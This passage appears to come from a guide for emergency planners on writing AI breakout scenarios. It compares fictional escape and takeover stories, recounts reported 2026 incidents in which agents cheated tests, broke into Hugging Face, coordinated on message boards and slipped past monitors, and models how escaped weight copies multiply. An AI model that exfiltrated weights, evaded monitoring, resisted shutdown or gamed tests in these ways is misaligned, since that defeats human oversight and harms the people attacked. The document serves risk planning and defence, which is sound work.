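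The rest of the scenario is about institutions. AI matches people at most tasks around 2029. In the early 2030s, American regulators lose track of the economy, and AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts. General-purpose robots arrive later that decade. After 2040, private cities provide most of the security, and the United States survives as scattered areas of order. Shortly before 2045, a group of engineers finishes training a superintelligence and wants to switch it on, and no remaining authority can stop them.

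### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Capability at escape | Covert or noticed | Computing power | Means of acting in the physical world | First responder | Time from escape to outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Expert programmer, below the best humans overall | Covert for about five days | Rented cloud, then a billion hijacked devices | Hijacked drones, later microscopic machines | Managers at a government laboratory, who double-check | Within a month | Extinction |
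| Hammond | Weak | Noticed | Infected computers | None | Governments and online platforms | About 20 years, with many other causes | The US fragments; superintelligence is about to start |
| Mukobi | Perhaps above any human who ever lived | Noticed within days | Google data centres, perhaps others | People it pays, threatens or converts | DeepMind | Two to three weeks | Open; the agent makes demands |
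| Clymer | Does almost all its developer's coding | Covert | Developer's chips and outside servers | Deceived scientists, criminal groups, cults, robots | Nobody in time | Up to about a year | Survivors surrender or lose |
| AI Futures Project, race ending | Better than any human AI researcher | No escape; caught, kept in use | Developer's data centres | Robot factories that governments approve | Developer's safety team | 2 years 8 months from the vote | Near-extinction |
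| AI Futures Project, slowdown ending | The same | No escape; caught | Developer's data centres | Not needed | Developer's safety team | Not applicable | Shutdown; people keep control |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | The same model, Agent-4 | Noticed | Machines across the internet | Enough to threaten mutual destruction | US and Chinese governments | A few months | Negotiated settlement |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Below superintelligence | Covert | Chips outside the developer | Human helpers, engineered disease | Nobody in time | Undated | Extinction |

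The two rows for *AI 2027* start with the same agent, with the same abilities and evidence against it, and differ only in what a committee of ten people decides. In the other rows, the agent has mostly escaped human control by the time anyone makes a decision as important.

### Why some take days and others decades

Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from how far an agent can improve itself after it escapes. Gwern estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about 200 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A 200-point advantage turns an even contest into roughly a 75 percent chance of winning. Clippy multiplies its computing power by more than 100 within days. A hundredfold increase alone would add 400 points, and by the standard Elo formula Clippy should then win about ten in eleven contests that were previously even.

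Better search alone would not have been enough for Clippy to win. By Tuesday the authorities have begun blocking its machines, and Gwern concedes that training a much larger model on hijacked devices would normally take so long that people would shut it down first. Clippy wins because it discovers a training method that does decades of work in days. A reader who doubts that such a method exists, or that an agent would find it in time, can accept everything before the discovery and still expect the humans to win.

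Hammond assumes the reverse. In his timeline, shortages of data and computing power prevent any sudden leap even after AI matches human ability, and the weak agents that leaked earlier cannot catch up with the labs. Clymer avoids the shortage by leaving one copy of U3 inside OpenEye, which pays to improve it.

Even an AI that surpasses humans intellectually may need time to gain physical power, and the scenarios differ on how much. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI systems surpass humans at every mental task by December 2027, but in the race ending they don't start killing people until two and a half years later. Agent-5 believes that people could still shut it down, so it works through existing institutions while factories build robots, reaching a million a month by the end of 2028. Gwern's story skips this stage by giving its AI, Clippy, self-replicating microscopic machines. In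 Mukobi's story, the expert thinks the AI, ALICE, may want to trade because chips, money and materials take time to collect and powerful institutions guard them.

An agent may also choose its own pace. Clippy considers lying low for years, which it thinks would improve its chances if nobody has noticed it. But only one copy of it exists at that point, and discovery would be fatal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding succeeds 90 percent of the time if the escape is still secret and never if it isn't, while rushing succeeds 60 percent of the time either way. Rushing is then better only if the chance that someone has noticed is above one third. Clippy puts that chance close to zero and rushes anyway. Gwern calls this a mistake, so the pace of the fastest extinction in the group depends partly on Clippy's misjudgement.

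In the comments on Mukobi's story, one reader argued that an AI clever enough to foresee bombed data centres and power cuts would cooperate until it could win outright, so people would never get a chance to act. Another replied that AI models are consistently overconfident, and that monitoring has some chance of catching them. Events in 2026 support the second reader, at least for models at that level, because OpenAI's agents were noisy enough to crash the service they depended on.

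Two of the scenarios also differ on whether earlier escapes by weaker AIs leave governments better prepared for a later, more dangerous one. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a year of damage by weaker agents makes governments willing to cooperate, and they are able to act when Agent-4 escapes. In Hammond's scenario, leaks also provoke a response, but the institutions behind it weaken over the following decades and no longer exist when the greater danger arrives. Neither writer can cite a precedent, so a planner could reasonably write the same breakout twice, once with governments that are able to respond and once with governments that are not.

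### Stated assumptions and storytelling

Some of these differences are deliberate, and the AI Futures Project is the most explicit about its own. The group wrote its original scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, with no particular ending in mind. It wrote the slowdown ending afterwards by looking for the most likely route from the same branch point to a world where people stay in charge.

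The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario works more like an experiment, with two main changes from the original: OpenBrain has close competitors, and Agent-4 is willing to resist shutdown. The group kept the original dates, even though 2027 was not its median forecast for superhuman AI, because changing too much at once would hide what caused what. It also lists smaller changes, including a more competent US government and more persuasive AI, which blur the comparison a little, but a reader can still trace most of the new plot to the two main changes.

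Yudkowsky and Soares are unusually frank about their storytelling choices. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website says they chose the set-up "Because it's plausible and easy to write." Galvanic, the AI company in the story, has AI supervisors and traps for misbehaving models. Under the heading *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that they wanted to give Sable, its AI, a challenge, because readers might otherwise think it won only because the authors were cynical about companies. Under *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they defend the company's inadequate caution as realistic, but add that a more cautious company would have meant a later escape by a cleverer AI, which is harder to write.

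*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes the story's course of events as especially slow and comprehensible among the plausible ones. If Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself, the story could have gone almost straight from its first chapter to its last. The long middle, in which Sable gains helpers and money, is there largely because readers can follow it, so planners shouldn't take it as evidence that responders would get that much time.

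Sable also has a human-like long-term memory and thinks better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story, left out both features for simplicity, and argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. If so, the two features matter less to the plot than they seem to.

Gwern set out to imagine a sudden takeover using only known effects in machine learning. Much of the story's technical detail serves that aim, but the humans' bad luck does not. The tripwires fail, the one system that identifies the danger reports to managers who can't act, and the internet shutdown hurts mainly law-abiding people. Each failure is believable on its own, and together they make good satire, but they also mean that no defence in the story gets a fair test.

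Mukobi presents his piece as hastily written fiction about one possible future and expects most of its guesses to be wrong. In the comments he calls the one-year pace aggressive and suggests about three years as his middle estimate. The story's format also shapes its plot. An expert can only brief an official on an escape that somebody has already discovered, so ALICE's had to become public quickly. A reader asked why nobody pulls the plug, and the question goes largely unanswered because the story ends at the telephone call.

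Hammond's leak is small because he wants to show that milder AI troubles can ruin the institutions people will need to handle the worst one. A catastrophic breakout in 2026 would have undermined that argument, which assumes from the start that the US government changes "minimally or not at all".

### The stories beside the events of 2026

Of the seven writers, Gwern came closest to the motive of OpenAI's agents, which were trying to get a better test result. Gwern's HQU leaves because it expects a very large reward for doing so, not because it has a grudge. In both cases, the trouble also starts with something people had published. HQU reads fiction about a rogue AI and concludes that the story may be about itself. The agents of July 2026 read a research paper about their test and wrongly concluded that a hidden check was monitoring them. None of the seven writers built a plot around an agent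 that is mistaken about its own situation, though that would be a simple and realistic first step.

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, gives the most accurate picture of cooperation between copies. Its individual copies of Agent-4 have no wish to survive, since engineers shut copies down all the time, but the collective protects itself. In July some of OpenAI's agents likewise gave up their own chances in order to help the others. They were much more loosely organised, however. Agent-4's copies share a memory and a set of drives from training, whereas OpenAI's agents met on an improvised message board, and at least one of them refused to join the attack. Clippy and ALICE behave like single minds, so a responder who has rehearsed only against those two might not think to look for a message board and cut it off.

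None of the seven scenarios has a victim that recognises an AI agent at work and raises the alarm, as Hugging Face did. Gwern's traders notice the theft but not the AI behind it. The cloud provider in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* realises that its customer is an AI, but then somebody there goes into business with the weights. Otherwise, the developer or specialists usually make the discovery. A developer can alert people who are able to stop the run, whereas a victim has to find out whom to call. In July that took from the 13th to the 20th. None of the scenarios shows two companies trying to work out whether they are looking at the same incident.

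Two fictional scenes of labs responding badly resemble what later happened at OpenAI. In Gwern's story, laboratory managers receive a correct warning and decide to check it again. OpenAI's on-call staff were similarly slow to act on the alert of 27 June 2026. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. OpenAI's repair in July kept its agents off the internet for less than two days.

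The largest difference is whether the AI's weights leave the developer's control. In six of the seven scenarios, copies of an AI run beyond that control, and in most of those six this leads to the later events. OpenAI could stop its own runs in July 2026 because the weights apparently stayed on its systems. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the only one of the seven scenarios in which a developer removes the danger by shutting down its own machines, and the agent in it had never left them.

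## Choosing which kind of breakout to plan for

Before writing any events, a planner should settle seven things on paper: whether the weights leave the lab, what the agent can do, what its goals are, how many agents act together, who notices, how good the developer's security is, and what the outside world has prepared. A planner who skips this step will still settle all seven while writing, usually by choosing whatever keeps the plot moving.

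The paper is an assumption sheet with a row for each setting and a note of each entry's source. An entry is "observed" if it has happened in a documented incident or test, "extrapolated" if a named source projects it from such evidence, and "invented" if the planner made it up. An invented entry is acceptable as long as the minister reading the scenario can see that it is invented.

### How much damage to aim for

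A planner also needs to estimate roughly how large the whole event would be. The degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed are a reasonable starting point, provided the planner knows how they were developed.

The team began with 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They kept a passage if it used a story or a detailed argument to explain how an outcome would come about, and if it fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios met both criteria. They then dropped every scenario whose outcome was too vague for them to estimate its cost, which left twelve: four of human extinction, two each of engineered pandemics and infrastructure failure, and one each of war, economic disruption, hacking and the manipulation of people.

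The team used cost to measure severity, reasoning that an event costs more when it hurts more people more badly. In one scenario, an AI security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks. The team estimated its cost at $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, based on what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth with an older estimate that values a human life at $50,000, and got $543.5 trillion.

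Those prices separate the three degrees:

- A deviation costs less than about $1.4 billion and is fairly easy to contain. The figure is a US government threshold from 2011, adjusted for inflation, above which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control, which people can still contain, covers everything from there up to an existential catastrophe. Eight of the twelve scenarios are of this degree.
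- Strict loss of control is permanent, and the four extinction scenarios belong here.

None of the team's scenarios counted as a deviation. The least costly, in which an AI steals billions from financial systems, costs $3 billion (a footnote gives the lowest figure as $30 billion). Stix and colleagues infer that deviations are not loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it. The break-in at Hugging Face almost certainly cost less than $1.4 billion, so anyone who plans only for "loss of control" in this sense would leave out the one kind of breakout that has happened.

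The measure of persistence has a bigger problem. The team used the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity, since harm that takes longer to stop usually costs more. Every scenario on their graph therefore lies on a single diagonal line. But a copy of Larkfield's weights could sit on somebody's disk for a year, doing no damage, and still be impossible to recall. Stix and colleagues list mismatches like this as a subject for future research. Until then, a planner should record separately what the event costs and how hard it is to stop.

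Writing the cost in dollars also helps. The graph is logarithmic, with $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100, so a $10 million clean-up at the billing firm would score 47.

The team's recommendations don't depend on the graph. Researchers disagree about which abilities lead to loss of control, and at what level, so Stix and colleagues recommend that developers and officials limit three things they can already control. The first is the deployment context, meaning what a system is for and where it runs; critical infrastructure, the military and AI research all count as high-stakes. The second is affordances, the resources and openings available to the system, such as internet access. The third is permissions, meaning what the system may do with those affordances. A system should get only the access its task requires, and somebody should think through every action that this access would allow.

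OpenAI's package service met half of that advice because the agents needed it, but it also let them do things nobody had intended. It is hard for an engineer setting up a test to think through every possible action.

In the longer run, the team expects competition to erode these limits. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has, or could get, enough access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault that involves no wrong aim. Nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance, so the team sees every deployment from then on as risking loss of control. To hold that off indefinitely, it recommends layers of defence, including threat models, rules on deployment, testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

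How pessimistic that should make a planner depends on whether the risk falls over time. If the chance of losing control were 1 percent every year, a number chosen only for illustration, loss of control would become more likely than not after 69 years. If the chance started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total would never reach 2 percent. Stix and colleagues don't rule out such a decline, but emergency plans are worth writing in either case.

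### What the agent can do

The best evidence on ability comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report on the agents that four leading developers were using internally in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

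According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He concluded that a real one could get started but would be caught within days, or weeks at most, because doing anything significant takes many actions. METR also gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, and they could barely tell which were which. Another model was given $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four attempts. That is encouraging if a rogue agent has to pay for its own chips.

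All of this supports a mild setting, but METR expected its conclusion to go out of date within months. It was tested even sooner, in July 2026, when OpenAI took more than a week to recognise an attack by its own agents. Strictly speaking, the conclusion held, because it was about a company that is actively looking, and OpenAI stopped the test in an afternoon once it was looking. But a plan that assumes an active investigation from the first day leaves out most of what went wrong.

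Ajeya Cotra, who worked on both METR's report and the investigation of the July attack, has since become more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) expects that leading agents will probably be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months. She wrote this at the end of August, so the six months end a few days before Larkfield's test begins on 3 March 2027. This is one investigator's personal forecast of what agents could do, and it doesn't cover whether any of them will do it.

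A severe setting might also let the agent improve itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A scenario set in 2027 would involve newer models.

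### What it is after

In a mild scenario, the agent breaks rules to finish its task. This is by far the better documented of the two kinds of breakout. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but it knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Models cheat much more often on harder tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts, 80,000 Hours reports. Companies publish much lower rates because they mostly measure easier tasks. In another test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older AI model through an account, but the account had no credit left, so it found a free model online to use instead. Similarly, an agent that runs short of computing power has an ordinary reason to get more, which is to finish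 its task.

In a severe setting, the agent's goal is to stay free. Cotra bases her case for this setting on how quickly agents' behaviour has changed. In early 2026, the typical publicly documented cheat was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. By July, more than a thousand agents were working on projects that outlasted any one of them. She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents could be motivated to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment going inside the company. The weak point is that the July agents were still trying to pass a test, so further change of the same kind might only produce more elaborate cheating.

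Ross Gruetzemacher's division of cases into accidental and adversarial is adequate for a first sort, but responders need something they can check, so it is more useful to write down what the agent does when its test ends. If it stops using the billing firm's server, Larkfield can concentrate on cleaning up, but if it continues, Larkfield has to deal with an opponent.

### Whether the weights leave, and how well the lab guards them

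These are separate rows on the sheet, but a planner has to fill them in together, because an agent must be much more capable to get weights out of a well-guarded lab.

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to model weights, according to 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. So an agent at Anthropic or OpenAI that had taken over one employee's access would still have needed a second person's approval to reach the weights. This requirement and the lack of any sign that weights left OpenAI in July are fair reasons to assume, in a mild scenario, that the weights stay inside the lab.

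Monitoring is harder to judge. METR's researcher at Anthropic could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors weren't reading his notes. METR believes they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been. Today's models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor can usually read the equivalent of those notes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, thinks this advantage is disappearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he told US senators that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor while their hacking is rapidly becoming superhuman. He added that at least one group of agents had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. If agents can do that, a planner can't rely on the approval rule alone.

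The choice also depends on who is planning. A lab should base its scenario on its own security, including the weaknesses. A government has to plan for the least secure lab that has a dangerous model, since one breakout is enough to cause serious harm.

### One agent or many

A scenario with a single agent is easier to write and to explain to a minister, and METR's minimal rogue deployment would be about that size. The researcher at Anthropic found that such a deployment, if unmonitored, might have enough computing power to run roughly one copy of a leading model.

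The record favours planning for a breakout by many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test runs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor to the message board's founder handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also traced work back to it in 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents. Losing that coordinator would have hurt the operation, but most of the assignments came from others.

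A severe scenario could use Kokotajlo's expectation that groups will be hundreds of times larger once companies automate their research. The company would then have hundreds of thousands of agents, all deliberately deployed. Responders would have to pick out the misbehaving agents from a workforce the company depends on, and stopping all the agents would also halt the company's work.

### Who notices

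A planner should write down on the sheet who discovers the escape, what they think it is and whom they tell. An entry such as "The escape is discovered on day seven" is too vague.

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a think tank's analysis, credits Hugging Face with stopping the July attack. This incident can serve as the basis for a mild scenario in which a competent victim raises the alarm. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes a different incident, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public, which suggests that a developer can notice a breakout without telling anyone else.

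The agents on the wiki also made some of their edits under an administrator's name or a nearly identical one. Nobody knows why. The deception was small, but people could see it, whereas the July agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

That difference is the main argument for a severe setting. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have hidden better if they had been concerned about human investigators. Kokotajlo adds that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is becoming weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Neither estimates how long a careful agent could stay hidden, so any figure a planner uses, such as six months, is the planner's own assumption.

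### What the outside world has prepared

More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, have signed up to a joint effort on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They also warn that there is only a "limited window" to prepare for worse attacks, so signing up is stronger evidence that they are concerned than that they are ready.

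After the July incident, lawmakers in Washington proposed bills including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and another that would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. Both were still proposals when Reuters published *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Planners who write a scenario in which an official uses a power from either bill need to label that power as invented until Congress passes that bill.

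A severe setting needs no invention here, because plenty of firms are as poorly equipped as the billing firm in the Larkfield story.

### The sheet filled in

Here are two versions of the Larkfield breakout. The severe version stops at bounded loss of control, because nobody would be left to respond after a strict loss of control.

| Setting | Moderate case | Basis | Severe case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
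| What the agent can do | Break into an outside firm, but not survive a determined search | Observed | Stay hidden for months, even from people looking for it | Extrapolated |
| What it is after | A pass on its test | Observed | To keep running after the test ends | Extrapolated |
| Weights | Stay at Larkfield | Observed, as far as anyone has published | A copy leaves on 8 March | Invented |
| Number of agents | About 700, with a shared message board | Observed | 200,000 inside Larkfield | Extrapolated |
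| Who notices | Larkfield's staff see signs on the first day and let the test run; a victim raises the alarm later | Observed | Nobody suspects Larkfield for six months | Extrapolated, but the six months are invented |
| Security at the lab | Two people must approve access to weights | Observed | One employee's login is enough | Extrapolated from the lack of a known rule at some labs |
| Outside preparation | The victim has its own detection system | Observed | The victim learns of the break-in from somebody else | Observed |
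| Cost | $10 million, a deviation | Invented | $5 billion, bounded loss of control | Invented |
| How hard it is to stop | Larkfield ends the run in an afternoon | Observed | Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone | Invented |

Each entry should also carry a date, which the table leaves out to save space. The entry "Cannot survive a determined search" is based on agents from early 2026, so anyone using the sheet in 2027 should check it again first.

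Almost everything in the moderate case has been observed, so a sceptical reader can object to little except the cost. Most rows of the severe case also have evidence behind them, but the escape of the weights is the planner's assumption, and most of the later events depend on it. A planner presenting the severe case to a minister should state that assumption upfront.

Writing only these two would be a mistake. When every row is at its severe setting, most of Larkfield's defences fail by assumption, so nobody learns which of them mattered. Two options in each of the seven settings give 128 combinations, which is far too many to write, and some are absurd. A better third scenario keeps the moderate entries and changes only the weights row, along with the cost and the difficulty of stopping the agent that follow from it. The agent is no cleverer, the victim still raises the alarm, and two people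 still have to approve access, so the planner must explain how a copy got out anyway. Perhaps a second employee approved a routine-looking request late on a Friday. Larkfield then stops its test in an afternoon, as before, but finds that the breakout continues.

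## Writing the sequence of events and setting its dates

The third Larkfield scenario, in which a fairly ordinary agent gets a copy of its own weights out of the lab, has assumptions but no dates yet. The writer first puts the events in order and gives each gap between them a length, labelled as observed, extrapolated or invented. Adding up the gaps then gives the dates. The writer starts with the gaps because a planner can find evidence for a gap, such as how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents, far more easily than for a date.

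The first date has to come from a source outside the sequence, such as a forecast. The AI Futures Project chose 2027 because it was the team's mode, or single most likely year, for superhuman AI. The median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, is later than the mode when much of the probability lies in distant years. A response plan can use either, provided the agent's abilities are plausible for the year chosen.

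### Seven stages

Most breakouts can be written in seven stages. Each stage has a branch point, which the writer should settle with a fact that somebody could in principle look up. A claim like "the agent is clever enough" is no use because nobody can act on it.

| Stage | Branch point | Fact that decides it | What responders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signals | Somebody pauses the test, or lets it run | Whether the person who gets the alert may stop a test alone | An alert from a test that often produces alerts |
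| Exit | Only commands leave the lab, or the weights do too | Whether the second approver checks what is in a large file | A transfer with two valid approvals |
| Unnoticed activity | The copy gets chips to run on, or sits on a disk | Whether it has money or a working account | A cloud company has a new customer who pays on time |
| Discovery | The first person to notice raises the alarm, or closes the case | Whether somebody on duty can rate the alert as serious | Small oddities on several systems |
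| Attribution | Victim and developer compare evidence, or work separately | Whether the victim's logs contain something the developer can search for | An intruder with no name and no demands |
| Containment | Stopping the test ends the activity, or doesn't | Whether a copy is running elsewhere | Quiet inside the lab, fresh activity outside |
| Aftermath or renewed growth | Copies disappear faster than new ones start, or more slowly | The removal rate compared with the growth rate | A falling count of the copies they know about |

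The last column takes the most work because the writer has to fill it in separately for each responder. The cloud company in the third row, for example, has no reason to think anything is wrong. It helps to keep two versions of the timeline side by side, one showing what happened and one showing what each party knew that day.

The order of the stages can change. Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before anyone knew whose they were, so some containment came before attribution. A scenario can also end at the first stage because somebody pauses the test, and that scenario is still worth writing.

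Here is the third Larkfield scenario with dates.

- Friday 5 March 2027. Agents under test reach the internet. An on-call engineer sees an alert and lets the test continue. That evening, a second employee approves a large file transfer that looks routine.
- Monday 8 March. The agents break into the billing firm, which in this version has its own detection system. The file also leaves Larkfield that day. It contains the model's weights, and by midnight a copy is running on rented chips.
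- Wednesday 10 March. The billing firm locks the intruders out.
- Saturday 13 March. It announces that an AI agent broke in and that it doesn't know whose.
- Wednesday 17 March. Larkfield recognises its own agents and stops the test that afternoon.
- Friday 26 March. Larkfield shuts down the last forgotten copy on its own machines. While checking its records, it learns what left on 8 March.

Except for the entries about the weights, the gaps between events match those in the July incident to the day, counting from when OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet after the repair. A sceptic can therefore dispute the entries about the weights but not the pace of the response.

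By 26 March the escaped copy has been running for 18 days. The scenario now needs to say how many copies exist, and we can't take that number from July.

### The growth formula

Other fields attach numbers to their stories as a matter of course. CFG gives the example of the socio-economic pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combine narratives about the world with careful modelling. A breakout needs a much smaller model. If copies set up further copies at a steady rate, their number after t days is

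N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number at the start and d is the doubling time in days. Turned round, the formula gives the doubling time behind any two published figures: divide the days between them by the number of doublings.

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independent writer's offshoot of the AI Futures Project's original scenario, gives a running count of rogue AIs: about 100,000 in November 2026, about 1 million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. It doesn't give a starting number, so the first row below assumes a single copy in mid-June 2026.

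| Period | Growth | Doublings | Days | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to mid-November 2026 | 1 to 100,000 | 16.6 | 153 | About 9 days |
| Mid-November 2026 to mid-April 2027 | 100,000 to 1 million | 3.3 | 151 | About 45 days |
| Mid-April to 1 July 2027 | 1 million to 1.7 million | 0.77 | 77 | About 100 days |

Nine days is the shortest doubling time consistent with the story. It could be longer because, in the timeline, many people release copies at about the same time, often with some cryptocurrency to get them started. If 1,000 copies began in June, the doubling time up to November would be 23 days.

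The doubling time determines how much the number of copies grows during a slow response. OpenAI's two most usable lags were 12 days, counted from the failed repair, and 55 days, counted from the first unauthorised internet access. With a 9-day doubling time, the number of copies multiplies by 2.5 in 12 days and by 69 in 55 days. With a 45-day doubling time, it multiplies by 1.2 and 2.3 over the same periods. A planner who expects the fast rate should spend heavily on catching a breakout in the first two weeks, while one who expects the slow rate can spend more on finding copies afterwards.

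### Removal and a ceiling

Responders will be taking copies down as well. Suppose that they could halve the population in h days if no new copies appeared. Then

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d − t/h)

and the population shrinks whenever h is smaller than d. Responders facing a 9-day doubling time have to remove more than 7 percent of all copies every day just to hold the number still. At 45 days, about 1.5 percent a day is enough.

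Governments removing copies of the AI could explain the first slowdown in the timeline, even without a shortage of hardware. If copies kept doubling every 9 days, but removal alone would halve their number every 11 days or slightly more, the net doubling time would be 45 days. The story is at least consistent with this, since its governments form teams to hunt rogue AIs within the first few months.

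A steady removal rate probably overstates the responders' success. In the timeline, they go after the most harmful copies first, and many of those hide badly. The remaining copies are quieter and harder to find, so h gets longer over time. The 3 percent with destructive goals never disappear entirely, partly because others keep joining them.

Real outbreaks show how much stopping a computer worm can depend on luck. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer without human help. WannaCry stopped after seven hours in 2017 because its code happened to include a kill switch. NotPetya, released the same year, was designed to limit the damage to Ukraine but still did severe harm around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did roughly $1 billion in damage and NotPetya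 roughly $10 billion. WannaCry is a precedent for a scenario in which responders find a kill switch on the first day, but it would be unwise to plan on finding one.

Growth also runs out of room. With a ceiling of K copies, and leaving removal aside, the formula becomes

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

This behaves like the first formula while copies are few and flattens out as they approach K. A reply beneath the timeline, apparently from its author, puts the ceiling at "a few million instances at most" because Agent-2, the model that most rogue AIs run on by then, is so large.

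With a ceiling of 2.2 million and a doubling time of 37 days, a population of 100,000 copies in mid-November grows to about 980,000 by mid-April and 1.7 million by 1 July. The match is close, but it shows little because two adjustable numbers can nearly always fit two data points. The calculation is more informative about the months before November. A population of 100,000 is under 5 percent of the ceiling, so lack of room can't explain why the doubling time rose from 9 days to 37. Either removal began to work or the population was large from the start. If the doubling time had been 37 days throughout, there would have been about 6,000 copies in June.

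A planner can also combine removal with the ceiling, in which case growth stops at K × (1 − d/h) copies. If responders needed 74 days to halve the population, twice the 37-day doubling time, the number of copies would settle at half the ceiling, or 1.1 million. The same formula gives the effect of faster removal. Cutting the halving time from 74 days to 50 would lower the number to about 570,000, and a halving time under 37 days would eventually eliminate all the copies.

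Writers need to define "copy" before putting any of this into a scenario. One set of chips holding one copy of the weights can serve many agents at once, as OpenAI's machines did in July. Responders have to find the sets of chips, but the harm depends more on how many agents those chips are running. The count in the timeline is in "instances", which could mean sets of chips or agents.

### What sets the pace

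Money is one limit on the doubling time. If each copy earns $100 a day more than its rent and setting up another costs $3,000, the population doubles every 30 days. If the copies earn nothing, the population doesn't grow unless they steal or somebody pays for it. The model in METR's money-making test earned nothing. The timeline avoids this problem because people supply the first funds and 70 percent of its rogue AIs specialise in earning.

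An escaped agent can steal resources for a while instead of earning money to pay for them. GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about $600,000* describes how human attackers took a digital key to METR's account for public AI models and used it for about three weeks. METR got the credits free from the developer, which perhaps made the loss easier to miss. An agent with a similar key needs no chips of its own until somebody cancels the key. The theft also provides a real example of activity going unnoticed for about three weeks at an organisation that studies this danger.

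How quickly an agent improves after it escapes affects every later date. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports Anthropic's view that, once models can fully improve themselves, progress would depend almost entirely on available computing power. If so, an escaped copy on a few dozen rented chips would fall further behind the lab every week. The timeline assumes something similar for November 2026, when its rogue AIs can adjust an existing model or improve the software around it but can't train a better one.

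Even so, small improvements could shorten the doubling time. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic experiments in which small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Without any retraining, the success rate at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. A writer who holds the growth rate constant assumes that the copies learn nothing from each other, which is hard to defend given the message boards of 2026.

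Physical action is slower and should be timed separately, because faster thinking does not make a culture grow or a lorry arrive sooner. In the timeline, a terrorist group with several copies of Agent-2 still needs months to develop a pathogen, because laboratory work takes time and the group's equipment is old. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, by the timeline's author, judges that the robot industry in *AI 2027* would probably be good enough for a takeover by October 2027, years before the AI in that story attempts one. Two careful readers of the same assumptions can evidently disagree by years about such dates, so a planner should mark the dates of physical events as the least certain in the scenario.

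### The dispute over hardware

How fast an escaped model can multiply depends mainly on chips, and here AI safety researchers disagree. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and that models this large have to run in data centres. Stored compactly at half a byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 2.5 terabytes. A common data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 32 chips. Renting 32 chips at an assumed $2 per chip per hour costs about $1,500 a day.

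Some researchers think limited access to chips would keep an escaped model from running many copies of itself. Police may struggle to stop the online crimes that bring in money, but cloud companies can refuse to rent chips to the model. A rogue population also becomes easier to notice as it grows. Others argue that many chips are already in private hands, that some sellers ask few questions, and that strict rules in some countries help little if the model can get chips in countries with laxer ones. A population split into separate groups could also survive losing most of them.

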